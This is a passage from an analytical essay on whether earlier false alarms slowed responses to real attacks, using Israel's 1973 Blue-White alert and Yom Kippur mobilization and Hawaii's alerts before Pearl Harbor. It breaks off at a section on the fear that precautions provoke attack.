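A better test is whether the people who hold an assumption can say in advance what would change their minds. The conception partly passes, because it specified the weapons Egypt was waiting for, and analysts did argue about the Scuds when they came. But watching for weapons could show only whether Egypt had met its old conditions for war, not whether Sadat had dropped them, which he could do without buying anything. The Egyptian army's movements at the canal could hardly count against the conception either, because analysts could call almost any of them an exercise.

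Zeira told the commission that he had counted on the special means of collection as a second test, which would show if his analysts were wrong. This was a sensible safeguard if the devices were as good as he thought, but he refused to use them when his own officers asked him to, partly because he was already sure the analysts were right.

Shalev could have written down on 1 October that he would abandon the low estimate of the likelihood of war if, for example, the Soviet Union began evacuating families while both Arab armies were at the front. By 5 October he would have had to change the estimate or explain to ministers why he was breaking his own rule.

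## The alert of May 1973 and the late mobilization of October

Three times in the two years before October 1973, Egypt seemed about to resume fighting and then didn't. The last time, in the spring of 1973, Israel began war preparations under the name Blue-White. A common view is that this experience made Israel's leaders reluctant to call up the reserves in October. If so, it is probably the best-known real case of the cry-wolf effect.

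### The alarms before October

Egypt and Israel had observed a ceasefire along the Suez Canal since August 1970. Elazar became Israel's chief of staff around the start of 1972. According to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, he later told ministers that Egypt had held its fire at the end of 1971 because it feared military failure.

In November 1972, Mossad sources reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December and then to prepare for a bigger operation. According to the report, he might not go through with it. Meir met her senior advisers on 1 December. Dayan thought Egypt would renew the fighting early in 1973, probably alongside Syria, but only through local shooting incidents. Zeira put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the canal at "close to zero". Elazar accepted Zeira's estimate but still wanted to prepare, because Sadat could do "illogical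 and stupid things". Zamir doubted both men's assessments and said Israel had to assume that fighting was possible in any scenario, though he too expected only local incidents.

Two days later, several ministers told the full government that it shouldn't rely so much on logic to judge the chance of war. Meir agreed. "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might," she said. In the following weeks Israel learned that Sadat had dropped the plan for the moment.

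The next alarm came in April. At a meeting in Meir's home on the 18th, Elazar said that Israel wasn't interested in war, but that if one broke out he wanted to hit the Arabs so hard that they would need years to recover. On the 24th, Zeira told Meir and other ministers that "authorized sources" had warned of an Egyptian and Syrian attack in the next month. He still thought an attack unlikely. He argued that Egypt knew it had no chance of winning and was exaggerating the threat of war to impress the world. The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown* summarized the minutes of these meetings when Israel released them.

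### What Blue-White consisted of

Dayan and Elazar prepared the army for war anyway. QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira’s successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) describes Blue-White as a redeployment of the army, and the usual accounts add a partial call-up of reserves. The historian Yoav Gelber, whose study draws on the minutes of government and general staff meetings, adds that the army revised its war plans down to the division level, the general staff held a series of long discussions, and Israel shared its analysis with the White House and the CIA. The government then directed the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer.

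Published figures for the cost of the May alert differ, and one is more than 11 million dollars. Such a total could include reservists' pay, the movement of units, or equipment that the army would have bought later anyway. Equipment bought in May would still have been useful in October, but the reservists' lost working days could not be recovered. Calculating the cost of the false alarm would therefore require subtracting whatever Israel would have spent without it.

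### The usual explanation for October

According to the usual explanation, Israel's leaders ordered an expensive response in the spring, and no war came, as Zeira had predicted. The leaders therefore deferred to him in the autumn and hesitated to pay for another mobilization.

QOSHE reports that insiders hailed Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm, and that neither Dayan nor Elazar readily challenged his analyses afterwards. Reviewing Uri Bar-Joseph's biography of Marwan for a CIA journal, Coffey (2016, *Intelligence in Public Media*) writes that Israelis worried a great deal about "crying wolf" because mobilization was so expensive and they faced threats on many fronts.

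But Dayan's respect for Zeira's judgement can't have come entirely from the spring, because he had already agreed with the logic of Zeira's assessment in December 1972, as had Elazar. If a false alarm weakens the response to the next one, the December alarm should also have weakened the response in April and May, but Israel did more then than it had in December. The December alarm had cost little, however, so this comparison is better evidence about trust than about reluctance to spend money.

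Gelber denies that Israel's leaders called up reserves in May 1973. If they did, their refusal to do so in early October, with the same adviser and similar signs of war, would be the strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect.

### Gelber's challenge

In *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), Gelber argues that the government, the general staff and the intelligence services did not consider war imminent in April and May. The steps they took were meant for the medium and long term and would have done nothing to stop an immediate attack. They called up the reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem, not because of the alarm.

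He instead attributes the excitement to the Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft that arrived in Egypt in April. They seemed to give Egypt the air power that, under the conception, it was waiting for. Israeli leaders could no longer dismiss the possibility of war, so they began preparing for one later in the year.

If Gelber is right about the parade, Israel refused to call up reserves against Egypt, or didn't consider it necessary, in both May and October. In October it even put the regular army on its highest alert. The reservists' pay would also have to be subtracted from the cost of Blue-White.

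The minutes of 24 April fit Gelber's account fairly well, since they show the head of intelligence telling ministers that an attack in May was unlikely. They are weaker evidence about Dayan and Elazar, who could have disagreed with him. Still, Gelber's use of minutes is an advantage over the usual account, which relies heavily on what people remembered after a disaster. Israelis who took part in the spring preparations had an obvious reason to remember them as a success.

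Gelber's argument doesn't fully rule out a cry-wolf effect, because the effect depends on what people believe about an earlier alarm. When Shalev reassured Meir on 3 October, he cited the spring as an alarm that his service had judged correctly. Officials could draw that lesson even if nobody had called up reservists because of the threat.

### Whether Sadat meant to attack in May

There are three main accounts of why war didn't come in the spring. In one, Israel's preparations deterred Sadat. In another, he intended to attack but postponed at Assad's request. In the third, Gelber argues that Egypt and Syria were not about to attack.

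The claim that Israel deterred Sadat is the weakest. It is true only if he was ready to attack in May and changed his mind because of what Israel did. Gelber concludes that Egyptian memoirs about the war preparations and the choice of date contradict this.

The account of a postponement is better supported. According to QOSHE, the Soviet Union had agreed to supply Assad with tanks and anti-aircraft missiles, and he needed a few months to absorb them. QOSHE doesn't cite an Egyptian or Syrian order to postpone, whereas the postponements of 1939–40 were signed. The growth of Syria's forces near the Golan Heights between May and October is consistent with a postponement, but this evidence is only circumstantial, since Syria would have wanted better air defences even without a plan to attack.

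An Israeli analyst who took seriously the possibility that the attack had been postponed would have grown more worried over the summer, because he would have expected the danger to rise as the new Syrian weapons came into service. One who thought the spring threat had been a bluff would have grown more relaxed.

The same argument went on in Washington. In an estimate of 17 May, American intelligence analysts judged that Sadat's threats could mean either that he was preparing to fight or that he was trying to stimulate diplomacy. They warned that if diplomacy disappointed him again, he might be unable to resist attacking. That month, less than five months before the war began, Roger Merrick, a fairly junior analyst at the State Department, wrote that without a credible American peace initiative the chance of war within six months was better than even.

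Yet by the autumn American analysts believed that Sadat's diplomacy since the spring was an admission that the Arabs weren't ready. A paper released by the CIA (2012) defends them, arguing that precedent made it reasonable to read his threats as a negotiating tactic. A more critical CIA (2012) paper reports that knowledgeable Egyptians had told the agency as early as May that it would be naive to think he was bluffing. The papers can both be right, since Sadat had used threats to get diplomatic movement before but might still fight if that failed.

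### Marwan's record

By October, Marwan had twice warned the Mossad of wars that didn't come, in December 1972 and in the spring of 1973, according to Rabinovich in *Revealing the source*. These may not have been false alarms. Mossad sources had reported an order from Sadat to open fire in December, and Israel later learned that he had backed away from the plan. If Sadat also postponed an attack in the spring, Marwan had correctly reported his intentions both times, even though Sadat didn't carry them out.

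Marwan still lost some trust because of the warnings. Coffey writes that after the spring Dayan no longer put much trust in his reports. Rabinovich told The Jewish Press (2014) that the earlier warnings had made some people believe Marwan less. Neither names anyone other than Dayan or says how much trust Marwan lost.

Some loss of trust was reasonable. Suppose Dayan was at first 80 per cent sure that Marwan was a good source. Suppose also that a good source's dates are right half the time, because leaders change their plans, and that a worthless source's dates are never right. A good source will then miss two dates in a row a quarter of the time, so after two misses Dayan should have been about 50 per cent sure of him. A third warning would still have meant a 25 per cent chance of attack on the day Marwan named. Calling up the reserves would have been worthwhile unless it cost more than a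 quarter of the harm it would prevent if the attack came.

Some writers suspect that the early warnings were part of an Egyptian deception. In September 2025 an investigation in the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth called Marwan the spearhead of that deception, according to Egypt Today's *Israeli media says Ashraf Marwan was ‘spearhead of Egyptian deception’* (2025). ICGS also makes a case against him and argues that the army's readiness had eroded before the real attack. If Egypt was using Marwan to send false alarms, it would have been trying to produce a cry-wolf effect.

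Most of the evidence suggests that Marwan was not a double agent. In *A Question of Loyalty*, Bar-Joseph reviews the arguments that he was and calls them groundless. Marwan gave Israel Egypt's actual war plans, which would have been a lot to give away just to win its trust, and his final warning got reservists moving before the attack. Supporters of the double-agent theory reply that the Arabs thought Israel needed several days to form its reserves into fighting units, so a warning on the last night would do them little harm. They also point out that Marwan said the attack would come at sunset, when it came at two in the afternoon. A critic of Bar-Joseph in Egypt Independent thinks this mistake helped the Egyptians in the first hours of battle. But Marwan made it because every earlier plan he had seen set the attack for sunset. Egypt and Syria had agreed on the new time only a couple of days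 before, when he was abroad.

### 5 October

On the night of 4–5 October, Israeli leaders learned how large the Soviet evacuation was. Despite Zeira's low estimate of the likelihood of war, Elazar put the regular army on its highest alert and reinforced the front lines. Any deference he had learned in the spring didn't stop him from taking this precaution.

Elazar was waiting for definite evidence and did not yet ask for the reserves. At that day's meetings, Zeira conceded that Egypt and Syria were technically able to attack, but assumed that Israel would "get better indications" if they were about to. Elazar said that he had no conclusive sign of an attack and no proof that one wasn't coming, according to The Australian Jewish News' *'Wrong assessments'*.

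At about five in the afternoon, a duty intelligence officer received an intercepted message explaining that the Soviets were leaving because a war on two fronts was about to begin. Zeira told the officer not to distribute it until Zamir had reported from London. Elazar later said that he would have ordered mobilization at once if he had seen the message. He had lost his job over the war, which gave him a reason to make this claim, but he had already run out of patience with Zeira's estimate when the message arrived.

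Even if Elazar had acted at five, the reserves would have had about 21 hours, less than half the two days Israel's plans required. To mobilize in time, Israel would have had to decide by the early afternoon of 4 October. The arguments on the morning of the war therefore explain only the last part of the delay.

### Zamir's decision in London

Zamir reached the meeting in London worried that this warning, too, would be a false alarm. According to the Daily Beast's extract from Bar-Joseph's biography, when Marwan told him that Sadat would attack the next day, Zamir asked what he based it on and kept pressing him. Marwan grew agitated and shouted, "How should I know?" He complained that Sadat might order everyone forward and then suddenly turn back.

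Zamir was thinking of a false alarm in 1959, not the one in May. The army had called up reserves in an unannounced emergency exercise, which frightened the country and led Egypt and Syria to call up their own reserves. The affair, which Israelis call the Night of the Ducks, ended the careers of the heads of military operations and military intelligence. Zamir, a senior officer at the time, knew that a mistaken mobilization on Yom Kippur, with soldiers leaving synagogues for the front, would be far worse. Before he telephoned Israel, the officer in charge of security for the meeting reminded him what had happened to the men responsible in 1959.

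He also considered telling his colleagues that Marwan had twice given similar warnings that came to nothing. Rabinovich writes that he left this out because the other signs were too strong and Marwan's report was too credible. His coded message gave Marwan's estimate of the chance of war as 99.9 per cent, with the small reservation "but then again, he is like that".

This is the clearest evidence from either day that a decision-maker was thinking about past false alarms. Zamir sent the warning even though he had reason to doubt the source and to fear for his career.

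### The morning of 6 October

When her military secretary telephoned with the warning, Meir told him she had known this would happen and asked what they should do. She reached her office at 07:30 and met Dayan, Elazar, Zeira and two other ministers at 08:05. They discussed how many reservists to call up and whether to strike first.

Dayan wanted to call up all the air force's reserves and one armoured division for each front, some 50,000 to 60,000 people. He said the army could finish that by evening and call up more during the night if necessary. If Israel called up everyone before anybody had fired a shot, he argued, the world would immediately call it the aggressor. Elazar wanted 200,000, and replied that calling up 70,000 or 200,000 made no diplomatic difference because people would blame Israel either way. He would rather Israel was blamed for starting the war and won it. Ynetnews' *Morning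 of Yom Kippur War* published these exchanges from the minutes.

Zeira still thought that Sadat might back down at the last minute. Meir at first favoured a gradual call-up, then moved towards Elazar's position. She said that if war came, Israel had to be in the best possible position. Dayan gave way and finally said that Elazar should call up the entire reserve force.

Elazar also proposed an air strike at noon to destroy the Syrian air force and then attack Syria's missiles, which he said would save many lives. Dayan opposed striking even five minutes before the enemy did. Meir admitted she was tempted but put off the decision, which in effect ruled out the strike. She thought Israel would soon need American weapons and diplomatic support. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had advised two Israeli ambassadors never to let Israel appear to have started a war.

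In *Golda Meir's Leadership in the Yom Kippur War*, Tsoref traces Meir's caution to 1957, when she was foreign minister and Israel had to give up the territory it had captured in Sinai the year before. She and Dayan also believed that the world had accepted a first strike in 1967 because Israel was small and exposed, and would not accept one in 1973, when its borders were much wider. On the afternoon of 7 October, with both fronts close to collapse, she said that if Israel faced such a situation again, it should ignore the world and let the army strike first.

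At 10:15 Meir promised the American ambassador that Israel wouldn't strike first. Kissinger passed the promise to the Soviets and the Egyptians and told an Israeli diplomat that Israel was now committed to it. Meir also wanted Egypt and Syria to learn that Israel knew of their plans. Marwan had suggested that news reports about those plans might stop the attack, and Zamir had proposed trying this. If the reports had stopped the attack, Marwan's warning for 6 October might have been remembered as his third false alarm.

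The full government met at noon. Dayan told ministers to expect the attack at six that evening. A siren sounded just after Meir said that it might come at four.

### The reasons people gave

| Who | What they opposed or put off | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Zeira, before the war | Calling up reserves | Israel couldn't mobilize each time the Arabs flexed their muscles, which would harm the public's nerves and the economy |
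| Zeira, 5 October | Raising the estimate of war | Better signs would come first |
| Elazar, 5 October | Calling up reserves that day | No conclusive sign of an attack |
| Dayan, 6 October | A full call-up | Israel would look like the aggressor, and could call more people later |
| Dayan and Meir, 6 October | A first strike | Israel needed American support |
| Dayan, on television that evening | An earlier call-up | Leaders had waited until they were certain of war |

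Nobody mentions the May alert or money in the exchanges Ynetnews published from the morning of 6 October. Dayan said that Israel couldn't strike first this time, and his reason was diplomatic.

Zeira had raised the economic cost earlier, when he told aides who argued for mobilization that intelligence had a duty not to "drive the public crazy" or undermine the economy. According to Jewish Virtual Library, the deputy chief of staff, Yisrael Tal, urged a call-up before the war because he thought wasting money was better than risking a disaster. Neither argument depends on the May alert, since a general with no experience of false alarms could still object to an expensive mobilization against an attack he thought unlikely.

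Some leaders also feared that a total call-up would lead to escalation. *Interlude*, a study of the army's alert, lists this fear along with overconfidence and a belief that the Arabs were only holding a large exercise.

### Confidence in the regular army

Israel's leaders could wait for certainty partly because, as Oren argues, they expected the regular army to hold without the reserves. According to an article in The Algemeiner, the air force commander, Mordechai Hod, had said that his aircraft could cover for the shortage of tanks in Sinai and hold off any Egyptian beachhead for 24 hours. In October, about 450 Israeli soldiers on the canal line faced 100,000 Egyptians, and on the Golan the Syrians outnumbered the Israelis by eight to one.

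INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, by Shmuel Even, credits Elazar with treating war as a risk to manage when he ordered the alert. But he and Dayan underestimated how badly the regular army would struggle before the reserves arrived. Dayan admitted during the war that he had underrated the Arabs and overrated Israel's ability to stop them.

If Elazar believed that the regular army would stop the attack, he would have expected the reserves to prevent little extra harm, so calling them up would have seemed worthwhile only if the chance of war was high. That reasoning would have been sensible, but his estimate of what the regular army could do was badly wrong.

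### How much the earlier alarms explain

Beliefs that didn't depend on the May alert are enough to explain most of the delay in October. Without the alert, Zeira would still have believed that Egypt wasn't ready for war, as he had said in December 1972. Elazar and Dayan would still have trusted the regular army, and Meir and Dayan would still have refused to strike first, for diplomatic reasons.

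The May alert probably gave Zeira more authority, which helped him reassure Meir and may have made Elazar slower to overrule him on 5 October. It probably also made Dayan trust Marwan less, just as Marwan was reporting that Sadat had changed his strategy. Anyone who disliked the expense of mobilization could have cited the alert as a recent example, though there is little sign that anyone did.

An earlier alarm can weaken a response in several ways, and the one that best fits this case is that the people who doubted the alarm gain credibility. Zeira's influence lasted even after Meir had decided to mobilize. Coffey writes that Zeira still didn't believe Sadat would fight a limited war and said so to the general commanding the Sinai front, who didn't take the mobilization orders seriously. The commander on the northern front did take them seriously, which Coffey thinks helped to save the Golan.

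The evidence that blame or exhaustion delayed the mobilization is much weaker. The officers who lost their careers over a mobilization did so in 1959, and Israel called up its whole reserve force on 6 October without any argument about whether it could pay. Distrust of Marwan can't explain the delay either, because leaders also dismissed warnings from other sources and acted within hours once Marwan gave them a date.

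Without the spring alert, Israel's reserves would probably still have been at home on 5 October. Israel might have called them up that afternoon instead of the next morning if Elazar had been more willing to act against Zeira's advice.

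## Hawaii from the alert of 1940 to the sabotage alert of 1941

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the American army in Hawaii had been on alert for ten days, but only against sabotage. Eighteen months earlier, under a different general, it had prepared for an attack from across the Pacific that never came. If that alert made the army slower to prepare in 1941, Pearl Harbor is an example of the cry-wolf effect.

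### The alert of June 1940

The US fleet moved its base from California to Pearl Harbor, on Oahu, in May 1940. In June, Japan and the Soviet Union settled some of their differences, and George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, feared that this left Japan freer to attack the United States. On 17 June he told General Charles Herron, who commanded the Army's forces in Hawaii, to alert his "complete defensive organization to deal with possible transpacific raid". Herron had to avoid causing public hysteria or arousing the curiosity of newspapers and foreign agents, so Marshall suggested presenting the alert as a manoeuvre. The alert would last until further orders.

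Herron put the measures into effect. Two days later, Washington let him start relaxing them as long as he kept guards at critical points. After a quiet month the Army eased the alert again. Marshall drafted a letter explaining that he had feared a raid on Oahu after the fleet left Hawaii. According to *The Nation's Outlying Defenses in 1941*, part of the Army's official history, he never sent it, apparently because an explanation seemed unnecessary. Part of the fleet did leave for a few days around 24 June. *Feint at Panama Canal*, a newspaper report on a later inquiry, describes the voyage as a ruse to see whether Japanese agents would try to sabotage the canal.

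The warning behind the alert was probably a false alarm. Japanese naval officers had considered a submarine attack on the fleet in Hawaiian waters, but they didn't propose an air attack on Pearl Harbor until January 1941. Herron stayed vigilant after the alert passed without an attack. In October he wrote to Marshall that "precautions must increase", and in December he called a system for detecting aircraft the most urgent item in Hawaii's defence.

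### General Short's three levels

General Walter Short replaced Herron on 7 February 1941. Marshall wrote to Short that the real dangers were sabotage and a surprise raid by aircraft and submarines. Two weeks earlier, the secretary of the navy had ranked air attack above sabotage. That spring the senior Army and Navy air officers in Hawaii warned that Japan might attack the fleet at dawn, before declaring war.

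On 25 July, Washington warned Short that it was about to impose economic sanctions on Japan. It didn't expect Japan to respond with force at once, but advised him to take precautions. He ordered a full alert, and his chief of staff told reporters that the troops were going on a ten-day manoeuvre. According to *The Pearl Harbor Attack*, from another volume of the Army's official history, Short ended the alert after several days but left guards on bridges, public utilities and the Honolulu waterfront.

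On 5 November Short issued a procedure with three alert levels. The Roberts Commission, the first full inquiry into the attack, included the definitions in its report (U.S. Senate, 1942). *Hawaiian Air Force* describes what the Army would do at each level.

| Alert | Threat | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | Sabotage and uprisings, "with no threat from without" | Guard aircraft and important sites, and store ammunition not needed for training |
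| No. 2 | Attack by aircraft, ships or submarines, as well as sabotage | Prepare antiaircraft guns and fighters for action, and open the air warning centre |
| No. 3 | Invasion, as well as the threats above | Move all troops to battle positions |

At the lowest of Short's three alert levels, the Army was preparing for sabotage, not the threat that had worried Marshall in 1940, and it had no special protection against an air raid. A person who hears only that a force is on its lowest alert may mistakenly assume that it is somewhat ready for everything.

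### The warning of 27 November

By late November, American officials expected war with Japan. On the 26th, Secretary of State Cordell Hull gave Japan's envoys terms he did not expect their government to accept. Marshall was away at manoeuvres the next day, so Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, worked on a warning with General Leonard Gerow, the Army's head of war plans, and Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the Navy. They wrote it mainly for General Douglas MacArthur in the Philippines and sent slightly altered versions to Hawaii, Panama and the West Coast.

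They began by telling Short that talks with Japan appeared to be over, with only "the barest possibilities" that Tokyo would offer to continue. Gerow later testified that an earlier draft had stated flatly that the talks were over, but that they softened it because of Hull's account of the situation.

They then described Japan's next move as "unpredictable but hostile action possible at any moment", without naming a likely target. Stark began his parallel message to Admiral Husband Kimmel, commander of the Pacific Fleet, by calling it a "war warning", but he listed the Philippines, the Thai and Malayan coast, and Borneo as likely targets. Short remembered seeing that message or a paraphrase of it, and it gave him little reason to expect an attack on Hawaii.

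The drafters wrote that if war was unavoidable, the United States wanted Japan to "commit the first overt act", but that this policy should not stop Short from defending his command.

The drafters next directed Short to undertake "such reconnaissance and other measures as you deem necessary". The reconnaissance instruction made sense for MacArthur, who was partly responsible for searching the seas around the Philippines. In Hawaii the Navy was responsible for long-range searches, so Short thought that whoever wrote the order did not know the local arrangements. The drafters left all other measures to his judgement.

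They added, for every commander except MacArthur, that these measures must not "alarm civil population or disclose intent". Herron later called Hawaii a "goldfish bowl" because people could see almost anything the Army did there. Marshall had given Herron a similar instruction in 1940, but had also told him to alert his whole command and suggested a cover story.

Finally, they told Short to report what he had done, to follow the existing war plan if fighting began, and to tell as few officers as possible. This secrecy may have kept the people who ran the radar from learning how close war was.

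### Why nobody corrected the reply

Short consulted only his chief of staff, ordered Alert No. 1, and replied within half an hour: "Report department alerted to prevent sabotage. Liaison with Navy." He later said that he feared sabotage most, had no information about an attack from outside, and could not carry on orderly training at either higher alert level.

The drafters had removed a warning about subversion from the main message, but Army intelligence sent one separately at about the same time. Short replied before seeing it and quoted the number of the main warning. *The War Reaches America*, another chapter of the Army's history, reports that Gerow admitted that he failed to connect the messages when the reply came in and that his division should have sent Short an inquiry.

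Stimson initialled Short's reply. Marshall's office stamped it, but his initials aren't on it, and he could not remember reading it. It was filed behind a reply from MacArthur that Marshall had initialled. Officials in Washington also thought Hawaii was the best-defended American outpost, so they had less reason to check what Short was doing. A hurried reader could have taken "liaison with Navy" in Short's reply to mean that he was arranging the rest of the defence.

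On 28 November the War Department sent two more messages to Hawaii about sabotage. Short thought they were a reply to his report, and answered with a long account of his guards and his cooperation with the FBI and other federal and territorial officials. His answer reached Marshall's office on 1 December, and again nobody commented. Short said this silence left him "100 percent convinced" that Washington agreed with him, because officials there knew much more than he did.

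Short had reported the threat he was preparing for without listing the threats he had left out. If Washington had also required him to report whether his guns had ammunition, whether his fighters could take off, and when his radar was running, an officer there could have seen the problem without knowing his system of alert levels. When alerts have several levels, a commander can truthfully report that he is on alert while his superiors believe he is ready for a different attack.

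### How the alert affected an air attack

The Army parked its aircraft close together so that fewer men could guard them, which made them easier targets from the air. Parking them this way was already the usual practice at the two main airfields, so Alert No. 1 didn't create the danger, but Alert No. 2 might have reduced it by getting fighters ready to fly. Some air officers wanted to disperse the aircraft, but General Frederick Martin, who commanded the Hawaiian Air Force, sided with Short.

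Soldiers boxed most of the antiaircraft ammunition and stored it far from the guns. At Wheeler Field, the main fighter base, they took machine-gun ammunition out of the aircraft, removed it from its belts and put it in a hangar. Japanese bombs hit the hangar and destroyed most of the ammunition.

Whether it is worth parking aircraft together to guard against sabotage depends on how likely sabotage and an air raid each are. Suppose the chance of sabotage is 20 per cent, and parking the aircraft together would save eight that saboteurs would otherwise destroy. The precaution then saves 1.6 aircraft on average. If it would also lead to the loss of 80 more aircraft in an air raid, it does more harm than good once the chance of a raid is above 2 per cent.

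Short did take one precaution against an air attack. He ordered his radar crews to operate from 4:00 to 7:00 each morning, when he thought a raid was most likely. In *Lieutenant General Walter C. Short* (1988), the Army officer David Richey writes that the crews had previously worked from 6:00 to 11:30 and, because Short didn't explain the change, thought he wanted to reduce wear on the equipment.

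On 7 December, one radar crew stayed on after 7:00 for practice. At 7:02, 53 minutes before the attack, they detected a large group of aircraft about 130 miles away. They reported it at 7:20 to an inexperienced lieutenant, who assumed the planes were American because he knew some might be in the area. The Army therefore detected the attack despite the shortened hours, but nobody recognized it. Richey estimates that even good radar procedures would have given the Army only 45 minutes' warning, too little time under Alert No. 1 to bring ammunition to the guns or get armed fighters into the air.

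### Whether earlier alarms slowed the response

Wohlstetter argued that repeated alerts and false reports of submarines had made people in Hawaii less responsive to new signs of danger. A cry-wolf effect could have affected the generals who chose the level of alert, the sailors watching the harbour, or officials in Washington.

The 1940 alert is a poor explanation for Short's decision. He wasn't in command then, so he had neither tired of the alarm nor been blamed for it. He could have learned about it from his staff or the files, but he didn't give it as a reason. Marshall, who had ordered the alert, was still in office, but he was away from Washington when Stimson and Gerow drafted the much looser order of November 1941. Gerow said they wanted to leave the commander free to act, and he didn't cite embarrassment over the 1940 alarm.

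Short's own alert in July is a better candidate for a cry-wolf effect. He prepared for an attack when Washington did not expect one, nothing happened, and four months later he did less in response to a stronger warning. In between, the Navy warned on 16 October that Japan might attack the United States, but within days the War Department told him that it expected no abrupt change in Japanese policy. He responded only by telling the men already guarding against sabotage to be more careful.

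This sequence fits the idea that earlier alarms had weakened Short's response, but his circumstances had also changed. During the autumn, the War Department began sending heavy bombers through Hawaii to the Philippines. Short had to prepare them for combat, and his trained heavy-bomber crews were busy ferrying them west. A full alert would therefore have disrupted more work in November than in July. When Short explained his decision, he mentioned training and the risk of sabotage, but not the July alert.

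The submarine reports fit Wohlstetter's argument somewhat better. At about 3:20 on the morning of the attack, the crew of a minesweeper told the destroyer *Ward* that they had seen a periscope near the harbour entrance. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference*, the *Ward* searched, found nothing and dismissed the report as bogus, and her captain went back to sleep. The periscope in fact belonged to a small Japanese submarine.

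Despite that disappointment, the captain acted on the next report. When another ship saw a submarine at about 6:30, the *Ward* and a patrol plane sank it within 15 minutes. The delay occurred ashore, where the naval base received the report at 7:12 and officers sent another destroyer to investigate but issued no alert. They may have been used to false contacts, as Wohlstetter thought. But the local naval commander, Admiral Claude Bloch, said he had thought only of a submarine attack and was so busy dealing with it that he neglected to tell Short. He could have fully believed the report and still not expected aircraft.

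In Washington, too many warnings may have made Stark reluctant to send another. On the morning of 7 December, Marshall wanted to tell the Pacific commanders that Japan would present what amounted to an ultimatum at one o'clock. Stark first replied that they had been warned enough and another message would only confuse them. He was reacting to the number of warnings rather than to false alarms, but his objection would have kept a real warning from the commanders. Marshall sent the message anyway. The Army's radio link to Hawaii was down, so a signals officer sent it by commercial telegraph, and the company's messenger delivered it to Army headquarters hours after the attack.

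### Other explanations for the sabotage alert

The fear of sabotage was sincere and widespread. Many people in Hawaii were of Japanese birth or descent, and Marshall said soon after the attack that he had expected "a terrific effort to cripple everything out there by sabotage". *Hawaiian Air Force* calls Short obsessed with the danger. But that summer he had opposed arresting Japanese consular agents who had failed to register, because he wanted to keep the goodwill of local Japanese residents. No sabotage followed. That alone doesn't show that Short's guards were unnecessary, but Army intelligence in Hawaii had seen no resident do anything that pointed to sabotage.

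Short was also reluctant to give up training, since many of his men were new and his airmen had to prepare for war elsewhere. He would have given it up more readily if he had thought an attack on Hawaii likely. Influential landowners and businesses would also have protested if he had moved antiaircraft guns into their assigned field positions.

Vague orders do not fully explain why Short chose a sabotage alert, because other commanders who received similar warnings from Washington in late November did more. General John DeWitt on the West Coast put San Francisco's harbour defences on alert, and General Frank Andrews in Panama reported a 24-hour alert that included his aircraft, antiaircraft guns and air warning service. Clearer wording might still have made a difference, since Short testified that he would probably have ordered Alert No. 3 if he had known that war was imminent.

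Divided command made the mistake harder to detect. Short and Kimmel each commanded his own forces and had agreed only to cooperate. Short assumed that the Navy was searching far out to sea, and Kimmel assumed that the Army's radar was fully in operation. They met on 27 November and on the first three days of December, mostly to discuss reinforcing other islands, and neither asked what the other was doing to protect Hawaii. Richey suggests that Short was so anxious to stay on good terms with Kimmel that he avoided hard questions.

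The best explanation is that almost nobody in authority expected an air attack on Hawaii. On the morning of 27 November, before the warning arrived, Kimmel asked his war plans officer about the chance of a surprise raid on Oahu. The officer answered "none", and nobody at the meeting disagreed. They thought Japan would not risk its aircraft carriers while most of the Pacific Fleet was at or near Hawaii. Because of this belief, Short thought Alert No. 1 was sufficient, and Washington had little reason to question his reply.

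The commanders had some evidence against this belief. Naval intelligence in Hawaii had lost track of most of Japan's carriers and, with no sign that they were at sea, concluded that they were in port. A later mathematical study, *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, finds that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was itself informative. Carriers preparing a surprise attack would also have been silent, so the lack of signals should have given little reassurance.

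If Marshall had repeated his June 1940 order on 27 November, Short could not have chosen to prepare only for sabotage. But Washington let Herron begin relaxing his alert after two days, and Short called off his own full alert in July after several days. If Short had followed a similar timetable in November, he might have been standing his forces down while the Japanese carriers were on their way.

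## The fear that precautions will provoke an attack

Keeping forces on alert for weeks may frighten the adversary as well as tire the troops. Some governments have held back after a warning because they feared that the adversary would mistake their preparations for the start of an attack and strike first. If they were right, preparing less was safer.

### What has to be true

A precaution can provoke an attack only if the adversary sees it and can't tell it from preparations to attack him. He must also expect to do better by striking first than by waiting. If he has already decided to attack, the precaution can't be what provokes him.

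Thomas Schelling gives the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether such mutual fear could increase a small chance of attack between two rational players.

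Suppose a country loses 40 units in a war if it strikes first and 100 if the enemy does. Its leader should strike first only if he thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 40 per cent. He puts the chance that the enemy wants a war at 20 per cent, which is too low to justify striking. But he also thinks that an enemy who doesn't want a war has a 30 per cent chance of attacking out of fear. That raises the total chance of attack to 44 per cent, so he strikes, even though he thinks the enemy probably doesn't want a war.

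If striking first meant a loss of 90 instead of 40, he would wait unless he was more than 90 per cent sure of an attack. The advantage of striking first therefore matters a great deal, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) makes it one of two conditions that determine how dangerous precautions are. The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. It is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. When defenders have the advantage, a state that fears attack strengthens its defences, and its neighbours can do the same without threatening anyone.

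A plan to strike first also makes false alarms more dangerous. Schelling points out in *The strategy of conflict* that a warning system can set off a war by mistaking a seagull for an attacking plane.

### The mobilizations of July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the strongest case for the fear of provocation. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914. Russia, which supported Serbia, ordered general mobilization on the 30th. Germany demanded that Russia stop, declared war on it on 1 August, and invaded Belgium on the 4th on its way to France. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia's slower army was ready, so every day of Russian mobilization left it less time.

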